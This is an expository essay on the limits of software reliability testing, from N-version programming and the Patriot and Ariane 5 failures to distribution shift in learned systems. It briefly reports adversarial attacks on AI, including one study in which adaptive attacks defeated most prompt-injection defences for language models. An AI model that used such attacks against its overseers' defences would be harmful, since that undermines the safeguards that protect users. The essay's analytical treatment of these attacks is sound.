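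Regulators have dealt with the problem in different ways. Under draft guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry in 1991, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that figure with about 30,000 trials, and a plant that needs more protection can add a separate safety system. The standard for airliner software set no numerical target, on the grounds that the available methods were not trustworthy enough, and relied on good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this approach demanded extreme reliability but accepted evidence that could not show it.

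Software can be very reliable even if no one has shown it in advance. American telephone switches, which McCarthy had cited as an example against the critics, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of lost service a year until a large breakdown in January 1990. The evidence for this reliability came from years of use on many switches.

### When the test inputs are the wrong ones

All these calculations assume that the system receives the same kinds of input in service as it did in the test. Engineers write an operational profile, which lists the kinds of input they expect the system to receive and how often they expect each to occur. They choose test inputs at random in the same proportions.

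A radar program might mishandle one ordinary signal in a million and one jammed signal in ten. If one signal in 10 million is jammed in peacetime and half are jammed in a war, the program fails on about one signal in a million in peacetime and one in 20 in the war. Testers who tried 3 million signals in peacetime proportions would have a 74 per cent chance of never seeing a jammed one.

Testers who know about jamming can allow for it, for example by jamming 1 per cent of the test signals. If 50 per cent of signals were then jammed in wartime, the failure rate could be at most 50 times the measured rate, provided that the jamming was of the same kind. But if the test never includes a certain kind of input, its results put no limit on how often the system will fail when that input arrives. The designers at Thule seem to have left radar echoes from the moon out of their tests.

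An intelligent enemy can choose inputs deliberately, whereas the calculation treats them as random. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years hardly matters to an IBM customer, but an enemy who discovers it can trigger it repeatedly from the first day of a war. The failure rate may also change as the enemy learns, and Butler and Finelli noted that a changing rate requires even more testing than a constant one.

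Engineers cannot assume that a system will be as reliable in war as it was in peacetime. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that no method existed for predicting reliability in one environment from tests in another. Armies can learn a good deal from exercises and earlier wars, but Parnas had pointed out that the right test inputs did not exist for a defence against a full nuclear attack.

### Three programs instead of one

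Aircraft designers protect against part failures by installing several copies of each part. Copying a program does not protect against its bugs, because every copy has them. In N-version programming, several teams instead each write a program from the same specification, and the computers vote on each answer.

Voting is much more reliable if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagined three programs that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong answer per run. If their failures are independent, the probability that two or more will fail together during an hour is about one in 90 million. If all three always fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help, and the probability is about one in 280.

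The Eastport Study Group asked for research on this question in December 1985. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had presented the first results of a relevant experiment that July, and published a fuller account in 1986. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, they ran it on a million simulated inputs, in proportions that people at Boeing considered realistic.

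The programs tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on seven inputs in 10,000, and the worst failed on nine in 1,000. But Knight and Leveson found that several programs failed on the same input much more often than chance would explain, and they rejected, at the 99 per cent confidence level, the assumption that the programs failed independently.

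Voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed on an average of four inputs in 100,000, about 18 times better than a single program. If failures had been independent, the groups would have been nearly 500 times better.

One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs written separately will both fail on about one input in 10,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, they would both fail on only one in a million.

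Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had promoted N-version programming, and three of his former students objected strongly. They said that Knight and Leveson had used a casual classroom process, a specification of only six pages and too few acceptance tests. They also said that a more disciplined experiment at UCLA had produced different results. It had found 82 faults in six programs before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

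Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that the 200 tests were only an entrance requirement and that the students had already tested their own programs. The longer specification at UCLA told programmers which algorithms to use, so it probably made their programs more alike. Their main objection was that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults instead of failures on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, quite different faults in unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes caused both to fail on the same input.

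*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA replication, which also found that the programs did not fail independently. The project used 20 programs from four universities and a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. Groups of three programs still failed about 30 times less often than single programs.

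The answer is convincing on Knight and Leveson's actual claim, which was that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently. They did not say the technique was useless. The critics were right that the programs were all small and written by students, so the results may not apply to large systems written by professionals. But there was no evidence that professionals would share fewer failures, and one participant with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a student who had none.

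For airliners, no practical experiment could justify assuming that programs fail independently. Suppose a single program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two programs fail together once in 10 million. Butler and Finelli point out that testers could run them for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and claim a system about 300 times more reliable than the real one.

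AI has made it much cheaper to produce several versions of the same program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI systems in place of students, using the same interceptor specification and 69 combinations of coding system, model and programming language. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined shared failures among 12 language models on 224 programming problems. Models trained on much the same code may well fail on the same inputs, so a large number of versions is not in itself evidence of safety. The rule about testing also applies to the models. If a model solved all 224 problems, the result would show only that it fails on no more than about 1.3 per cent of similar problems, with 95 per cent confidence.

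### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars have produced one of the largest public records of a learned system in operation. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, announced in *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) that its cars had driven a million miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Waymo says its safety data covered more than 270 million such miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026.

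Waymo reports that, over about 221 million miles to the end of March 2026, its vehicles had 47 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94 per cent. This implies about three such crashes, compared with 50 for human drivers. Three crashes in that distance are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is no more than one in about 28 million miles. The human rate used for comparison is about one in 4.4 million miles, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

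Deaths are harder to assess because they are rarer. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death, or 380 million with one, to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. Waymo has only just driven enough miles for the shorter test, which allows no deaths.

A record of 270 million miles is far too short to demonstrate the airliner target of one failure in a billion hours. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, that distance takes about 13.5 million hours. Even with no failures, this would support only a claim of at most one failure in 4.5 million hours, a rate over 200 times the target. Waymo reported earlier in 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the 3 billion failure-free hours needed to support the target would take nearly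 300 years.

The figures come from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in them, though it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator. The company notes that the reporting rules changed in June 2025, which could affect comparisons over time. Outside reviewers have also examined part of the record. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* describes a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles that found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries. The total also combines many versions of the software, so it measures the average performance of past versions rather than that of the latest one, which may be better or may have a new fault.

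Most of this evidence did not exist when the first cars went into service. Waymo calls the mileage data "retrospective validation" and says it uses other methods to decide whether its cars are ready. Conservative Bayesian methods support a similar gradual approach, in which an operator starts with a small fleet based on other evidence and gains confidence as the cars drive more. This approach is acceptable because a failure usually harms a few people and leaves time for a repair.

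The record also reflects a particular operational profile. It covers certain cities and provides little evidence about driving on snow, for example. A driverless army truck could cover another 270 million miles on the same streets without meeting a cratered road, a jammed satellite signal or false lane markings painted to send it into a ditch.

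## How does a failure in an unforeseen situation differ from an error that can be fixed?

A count of failures, such as the crash record of a driverless fleet, combines very different causes. One car may crash because a sensor broke, another because a programmer made a mistake, and another because it encountered a situation its designers had never considered. The critics of the 1980s expected failures of the last kind to continue however hard engineers worked.

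Separating four causes of failure helps in judging that claim. A part can break, as the chip at NORAD seems to have done in 1980. A program can have a bug. A specification can be wrong for a condition that people around the system already know about. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* gives the example of F-22 fighters that lost navigation and communication in 2007 when they crossed the International Date Line. Finally, a system can meet an unanticipated situation, as the Thule radar apparently did when the moon rose.

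These causes differ in how easily engineers can find them before use, and in how much a repair achieves.

| Cause | Can engineers find it before use at a bearable cost? | What does the repair cover? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken part | Usually, because parts fail at rates that engineers can measure | Every failure of that part, if there is a spare or an error check |
| Bug | Often, by review, testing or proof, though the rarest bugs can outlast any test | That bug, and sometimes all bugs of the same type |
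| Specification wrong for a known condition | Yes, if someone compares the specification with the way people will use the system | That condition, and any others that the comparison turns up |
| Unanticipated situation | Only by luck, or by long trials in real conditions | Often that situation alone |

Whether there is time to fix a failure depends more on how the system is used than on what caused the failure. Nobody could correct a missile defence system during an attack, so an ordinary bug could do as much damage as a failure in an unforeseen situation.

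Real failures do not always fit neatly into one row. The failures of a Patriot missile battery in 1991 and the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 are two of the best known. Both had thorough official inquiries, and both look different depending on whether one starts from the accident or from the years before it.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 other people. A Patriot battery stood nearby to protect the air base. It did not fire because, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), its computer was looking for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky.

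When a Patriot radar detected something that might be a Scud, the computer calculated where a Scud should appear next and ignored everything outside that area, which engineers call the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on, and the program had to convert this whole number before using it in the calculation. The computer, a 1970s design, could hold only 24 bits of the result. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second for every tick.

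| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After the system had run for about 20 hours, it would lose the Scud because the missile would fall outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its range gate was off by about five times the amount needed to lose the missile.

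The Patriot's designers did not expect it to be used as it was in the Gulf. They built it for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and expected crews to move it every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army kept its batteries running in fixed positions and used them against missiles flying at five times the speed of sound. The shift grows with both running time and the target's speed. Under the conditions the designers expected, it would have been roughly 11 metres after four hours, against a target at twice the speed of sound.

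The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. American commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their batteries because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot project office in Alabama. The data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The office knew that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. Since the shift grew steadily, the office could have worked out with one multiplication that this would happen after 20 hours. According to GAO, officials did not do this calculation. They assumed that other crews, unlike the Israelis, did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time.

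They corrected the program and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because arranging air and ground transport in wartime took that long. Meanwhile, any crew could have fixed the problem by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero.

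The Dhahran failure belongs in different rows of the table depending on who knew about the problem and when, though its cause in the program stayed the same. For the designers of the 1970s, a battery running for 100 hours against Scuds was probably an unanticipated situation. By 11 February 1991 it was a known condition for which the specification was wrong, and by 16 February a fix was ready and awaiting air transport. The crew at Dhahran apparently never learned how many hours the system could safely run.

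The repair was also limited to the clock and did not address the different problems that led the Patriot system to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### The first flight of Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after its ignition sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, traces the breakup to a number that was too large for the space a program had reserved for it.

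Ariane 5 steered by data from an inertial reference system, a unit that senses which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. It carried two of these units, one active and one backup. Both ran the same program, which was practically the same as the one on Ariane 4. Part of the program aligned the unit before launch and was useless after liftoff. Ariane 4's engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart it without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but its builders kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

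During those 40 seconds, the program calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot be larger than 32,767. The value never came near this limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the value became too large, and the standby unit stopped working. The active unit stopped less than a tenth of a second later for the same reason and sent a diagnostic message to the main computer. The main computer treated the message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. Aerodynamic forces then broke the rocket apart.

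The programmers had considered this sort of error, identified seven variables that might become too large, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were right for Ariane 4, but the partners in the Ariane 5 project had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

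Even so, the large number need not have destroyed the rocket, because nobody needed the result of the calculation. The specification required a unit to record the problem and shut down whenever its program met an operation it could not complete. This rule makes sense if a part has broken, because the healthy unit can take over. But if both units run the same faulty program, the rule shuts down both even though their hardware works. The board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. The Eastport Study Group had worried about this sort of shared software flaw in missile defence.

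The board wrote that the supplier could have found the error on the ground by mounting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for the planned flight. The project also ran many simulations of complete flights, but with a software imitation of the units instead of real ones. It had decided this in 1992 because it considered the units already tested and because simulated signals could not match their precision. The board thought these reasons technically valid, but judged that the project had taken a definite risk.

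A mathematical proof might also have helped. Anyone trying to prove that the number would always fit into 16 bits would have needed an upper limit for the horizontal velocity, and might then have asked which rocket the limit came from. Proving that the program met its specification would not have helped, because the supplier had followed the specification when it made the units shut down.

### Facts that nobody put together

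In each case, the program worked under the conditions it was written for until a change in use exposed a flaw. In hindsight, each flaw looks like a simple bug, because a drifting clock or a number that does not fit is easy to understand. Prokop classes both failures as programming errors.

Neither condition was entirely unforeseen, though. Ariane 5's engineers knew its trajectory because they had designed it, and the crews in Saudi Arabia knew how long their batteries had been running. In each case, one group knew the condition, another knew the program's limit or could have worked it out, and nobody compared the two. In the terms used here, both systems had specifications that were wrong for a known condition by the time they failed.

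The moonrise at Thule is closer to these cases than the critics allowed. Everyone knew that the moon rises, and radar engineers had already detected echoes from it. The cases differ in how obvious the necessary test was. Most engineers would put flying the unit along its planned trajectory, or leaving the battery on for as long as crews might, near the top of their list of tests, but they would put checking for the moon much further down, if they listed it at all.

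Hindsight can distort judgments about what cost is bearable. After an accident, the test that would have prevented it looks very cheap. Beforehand it was one of many possible tests, and a fair estimate of its cost would include all the others that seemed at least as worthwhile. The Ariane board acknowledged that reviews in a programme of that size dealt successfully with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures". The turntable test still looks affordable by this standard. So does leaving a new radar on for a month with its alarm disconnected, which would probably have revealed the radar echoes from the moon at Thule even if nobody had thought of them.

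### Where dangerous errors begin

Two famous accidents could easily be unrepresentative. Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory made a broader study in 1993, which *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarises. She examined the safety-related software errors that testers had found in two spacecraft, 87 in Voyager and 122 in Galileo. For each, she asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had caused it, and what weakness in the way people worked had made the mistake likely.

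In about half the cases, the program acted but did the wrong thing. Most errors inside a program arose because people had failed to recognise or understand a requirement, which is something the specification says the system must do. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind, the requirement was missing altogether. Errors where programs connected with other parts of the spacecraft usually came from poor communication between teams, especially between programmers and the engineers responsible for the whole system. Errors that did not affect safety more often began later, during program design.

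Testers caught all of these errors before the software went into use, so the study is only weak evidence about which dangerous mistakes testing misses. It is good evidence about where such mistakes begin, and it suggests that someone on the project often had the missing knowledge, much as someone knew Ariane 5's trajectory.

Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* examines 189 reports of the most serious anomalies on seven spacecraft after launch. Of these, 44 led to changes in the onboard software. Fifteen of the changes affected only the code, and nine only the design of the program. Eleven needed a new requirement, and none of these eleven corrected an old requirement that had been wrong. Seven of them responded to a rare event, such as a cloud of debris that kept a spacecraft from determining its position, and the other four made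 up for a failure or limitation of the hardware.

Lutz and Mikulski judged that the missing requirements involved subtle, rare or unexpected circumstances, and that understanding them in advance would have been difficult and expensive. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring the cost of foreseeing such events. Lutz and Mikulski could not easily see how to change the development process to prevent such omissions, although they thought that more thorough study of possible hazards would help. In a later article, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), they wrote that engineers go on discovering requirements after a system is in use.

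Spacecraft can often wait for a fix. When Deep Space 1 lost the instrument it used to determine which way it was pointing, engineers radioed it new software so that it could use its camera instead. A spacecraft between planets can wait while engineers work out a solution, as long as it has power and can still receive commands, but a spacecraft that is landing can't.

Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the experiment with 27 student programs, had worked on the safety of complex systems for almost 40 years when she described a landing of this kind in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019). In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs on the way down, and the movement produced brief false signals, as engineers had expected. But the programmers had learned that such signals meant the craft had landed. The legs and the software both met their requirements,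 but according to the accepted explanation, the software responded to the false signals by switching off the engines too early, and the craft crashed.

She also tells of a Navy pilot who followed instructions to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile. The software could choose a better-placed missile if something blocked the one the pilot had selected. An antenna blocked the dummy, so the software fired a live missile, again without any part having failed.

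In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Leveson claimed that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", but the evidence supports a weaker claim. Prokop examined 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in aerospace, and judged that in 40 per cent of them the program lacked code that would have prevented the problem. Only 18 per cent were conventional programming errors. But faulty stored data accounted for 16 per cent and wrong commands from operators for 11 per cent, and most of those are hard to blame on requirements. *Mars Code* (2014), an article on the software of a Mars rover, also lists basic coding and design errors among the main causes of anomalies in space missions.

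Part of the disagreement is about terminology. After the event, people can describe almost any bug as a missing requirement by saying that the specification should have forbidden it. Prokop noticed this, and added that real specifications contain far less detail than it would have taken to prevent many of the errors. Gaps in the inquiries also weaken the evidence. Leveson found that several official reports on spacecraft accidents blamed the software without investigating its development, so nobody can now say with confidence whether the mistake began in the requirements.

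Even if Leveson's claim were entirely correct, it would not show that the causes were unforeseeable. Prokop tried to count unforeseeable cases separately by asking whether a project could reasonably have known about the problem with the resources it had. For nine of the 55 incidents, or 16 per cent, the answer was no. Several involved aerodynamic effects that engineers had studied but did not fully understand. Prokop admits that these classifications are judgements, and some are debatable. For example, the nine include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which software responded to a faulty sensor, a kind of failure that aircraft designers routinely plan for.

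### Normal accidents and high reliability

Accidents in which sound parts interacted badly led the sociologist Charles Perrow to argue, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems affect one another in unexpected ways, and the systems are tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another so quickly that people have little chance to step in. Small failures can then combine into a large one. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

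A system with 100 parts has 100 possible single failures, but 4,950 pairs of parts that might fail together and 161,700 groups of three. Engineers can study all the single failures and perhaps most of the pairs. In a 1993 paper that Lutz and Mikulski quote, Hecht found that well-tested programs often fail because they cannot handle several rare conditions at once. Perrow also warned that safety devices can make the problem worse, since each one adds parts and new ways for them to interact.

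Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong. Aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control staff do complicated work at speed, yet have remarkably few disasters. The researchers credited leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, and a habit of learning from mistakes. Their view became known as high-reliability theory.

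Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear forces. He expected this to be a hard test for Perrow's theory, because those forces had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. But he found many near-accidents in the records. On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. In 1979, test data appeared on NORAD's live screens as a Soviet attack.

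In another of Sagan's cases, the Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling over the radar station at Thule to guard against false alarms. If the station went silent, the crew could say whether it had been attacked or had only lost communications. In January 1968, one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles away. If it had hit the station, or if a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost the radar and its backup at the same time, and might well have wrongly concluded that a war had begun.

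Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. La Porte objected that Sagan had made a straw man of the Berkeley group's work, because the group had described how some organisations avoid accidents without claiming that good management would prevent them all. The Thule crash can also support the case against Perrow. Leveson lists it among the incidents that did not lead to an accidental nuclear detonation, and credits simple mechanical safeguards that designers deliberately kept free of software.

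Near-accidents alone cannot settle which theory is right, because something stopped every one of them and each theory can explain why. Sagan's findings about learning are stronger evidence against the high-reliability school. Organisations often had reasons to play down their mistakes, and a mix-up between a test and an attack happened again after 17 years. The Berkeley group's best examples also had an advantage that nuclear forces lack. A carrier crew launches and lands aircraft day after day and soon discovers what it has overlooked. Nuclear crews can practise maintenance and handling in the same way, but they cannot get the same experience of fighting a nuclear war.

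### If every known failure could be fixed

Still, people found a remedy for nearly every failure described here once they understood it. Thule's engineers dealt with echoes from the moon, the Army corrected the Patriot's clock, and the Ariane board recommended switching off the alignment program after lift-off. The strongest objection to treating unanticipated situations as a separate class is therefore that they may be ordinary errors nobody has found yet. If so, the supposed limit on reliability is only a backlog of errors to find and fix.

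Much of the objection is right. No failure on record shows that there is a kind of situation computers cannot handle. None of these failures was inevitable, and modest effort could have prevented those at Dhahran and on Ariane 5. Later designers also learn from repairs what to consider, so a situation that surprised everyone in 1960 can become a routine test. The moonrise incident alone is not enough to establish a permanent limit.

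Engineers can usually write a rule for a situation once they can describe it exactly, so it is unsurprising that they can fix known failures. Their list of successful repairs would be the same whether ten dangerous situations remained undiscovered or ten thousand. To estimate how many remain, they would need to know how quickly new ones were turning up under realistic conditions. Adams's figures for IBM programs suggest that a great many very rare faults can remain, but they do not show that those faults are serious, so it does not follow that there will always be another disastrous surprise either.

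A repair also has to arrive in time. The corrected Patriot program had existed for nine days when the Scud hit Dhahran.

Engineers can do more than fix one situation at a time. The Ariane board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, whatever goes wrong inside them, which would protect a rocket against many errors that nobody has listed. NASA similarly requires that people be able to override the automation on its crewed spacecraft, and that the spacecraft survive at least one software error. Such measures are probably the best answer to the critics because they do not require engineers to predict the specific failure.

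General protections work best when a failure is easy to notice, and usually it isn't. In 85 per cent of the incidents Prokop examined, the software kept running and produced wrong results, as the Patriot's did, instead of stopping. General protections also depend on what their designers expect to go wrong. For example, the rule that shut down both of Ariane 5's units was a general protection designed to deal with broken parts.

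## Do systems that learn from data cope better with the unforeseen?

The programmers of the Patriot and Ariane 5 wrote rules for the conditions they expected. The builders of a learned system also choose which conditions it will handle, but less directly. To make a system that recognises tanks, they collect photographs, pay people to label them, and run a training program that adjusts millions of numbers inside the system until its answers match most of the labels. Nobody writes a rule about what a tank looks like or lists the conditions of use. But the photographs contain only certain kinds of weather, landscape and camera angle, so choosing them implicitly sets those conditions.

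Learning from data gets around an obstacle that looked decisive in 1984, when Ornstein, Smith and Suchman argued that people cannot write down their common sense because they mostly don't notice they are using it. A learned system can pick up a pattern that nobody has noticed. If engineers at Thule had recorded a month of radar signals and trained a system to tell missiles from everything else, they would still have had to simulate the missiles, but the recordings would have included the moon even if nobody had thought of it.

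The implied list can also contain things that no designer would have agreed to write down. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, discuss a program that Amazon designed to pick out promising job applicants. It rated women's applications lower than men's, probably because it had learned from the CVs of successful software engineers, most of whom were men. It favoured words such as "executed" and "captured", which men used more often. A reviewer would immediately have struck out a written rule to prefer men, but this preference was spread across thousands of old CVs.

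Chanda and Banerjee think it is unrealistic to expect the developers of driverless vehicles to imagine most of the unusual situations on the road. In one of their cases, a driverless shuttle bus in Las Vegas stopped for a reversing truck but did not sound its horn, so the truck scraped it. They propose that other AI systems search traffic-camera footage from hundreds of cities for events such as sudden swerves and horn blasts, and that developers train vehicles on simulations of what these searches find. This would catch many things that nobody had thought of, but only if they had already happened in front of a camera, so it would miss anything an enemy did for the first time.

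### How 95 per cent becomes 59

Developers usually keep back part of their data and test the finished system on it. The result estimates the expected error under training conditions, which is the average share of wrong answers on inputs like those the system learned from. Users, however, care about the expected error under conditions of use.

Both are weighted averages. Suppose that a share p(k) of the training inputs comes from condition k, such as fog, that the share in service is q(k), and that the system gets a fraction e(k) of such inputs wrong. Then:

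Expected error under training conditions = the sum of p(k) × e(k) over all conditions

Expected error under conditions of use = the sum of q(k) × e(k) over all conditions

A system's accuracy in use can differ greatly from its accuracy in testing, even if its error rate in each condition stays the same. For example, a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, might be 95 per cent accurate on 10,000 test images. Only 500 of those images show smoke, but they account for 400 of its 500 mistakes. If half the images in a war show smoke, its accuracy there will be about 59 per cent.

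| | Clear | Smoke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Mistakes in the test | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Wartime images | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected mistakes in wartime | 53 | 4,000 | 4,053 |

The classifier's accuracy falls from 95 to about 59 per cent, although nothing in it has changed.

Testers could have predicted this with simple arithmetic if they had counted the smoky images separately. Reporting results for each condition is therefore a useful precaution that takes little effort, but someone has to think of smoke as a category first. As with the jammed radar signals, a test without smoke would put no upper limit on the error rate in smoke. The calculation also assumes that wartime smoke looks like the smoke in the test, which it may not.

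### Why good test scores mislead

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. It can reduce accuracy even when it is too slight for people to notice. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley collected new test images for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The same year, Andrei Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unexpected rooms, on which accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points.

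Those classifiers are now outdated, but newer systems have related weaknesses. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. In one experiment, another model rewrote the instructions as a hurried person might type them, with abbreviations and spelling mistakes but the same meaning. Most of the leading models did almost as well as before on simulated airline customer service, but several did markedly worse on GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that can require web searches. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less harm when only a few actions are possible, whereas on the open web it can lead the agent to an entirely different search.

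An opponent can create a shift on purpose. MITRE's *You Call This Artificial "Intelligence"?* describes spectacles with patterned frames that defeat facial recognition, although a person would still easily recognise the wearer, and a self-driving car that missed a stop sign. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with stop signs, testing a sign classifier rather than a whole car. They put a few black and white stickers on a real sign, and the classifier mistook it for another sign of their choosing in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car.

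In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games, even though it played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It exploited a kind of position that KataGo misjudged, and strong human players could learn to do the same. KataGo had practised on millions of games but had never encountered an opponent who played like that, much as DARPA's radar had never encountered four aircraft that split up. Brian Smith's argument about models does not explain this failure, because the rules of Go are complete and the designers' model had left nothing out.

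Defences against deceptive inputs have a poor record. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 12 recent methods of protecting language models from malicious instructions. Most had stopped almost all of the known attacks that their inventors tried. Nasr and colleagues studied each defence, designed new attacks against it, and got past most of the 12 more than 90 per cent of the time.

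The third problem, underspecification, can mislead a buyer choosing between two systems. Many different settings of a model's numbers fit the training data about equally well, and the data cannot determine which of them training will produce. Two models may therefore score the same in testing but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In a 2019 experiment, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained the same language model 100 times on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random choices made in training. On the standard test, all 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from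 0 to 66.2 per cent.

A buyer who saw only the standard test would have had no reason to prefer one version to another. Similarly, in the rewording experiment of 2026, some models that coped well with careless typing in customer service did not cope with it on GAIA. Extra tests can reveal such differences, but only under conditions that the testers thought to include.

### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

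The best public evidence on military image recognition concerns Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Its budget is classified, and most of what outsiders know about the program comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on it in 2026.

The first algorithms went to Somalia at the end of 2017. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated an early report that, a week into combat trials, the software was identifying people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy. But according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, the special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. They later resumed using it with a contractor's help, and during one raid it spotted a person hiding in the bushes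 whom the human analysts had all missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

These two figures need not conflict. Suppose a drone passes over 100 vehicles and the software marks 80 of them, or 80 per cent. If it also marks 100 rocks and bushes, 100 of its 180 detections are false. A single accuracy figure does not show which of these rates it describes, and the second matters a great deal to analysts who have to check every detection.

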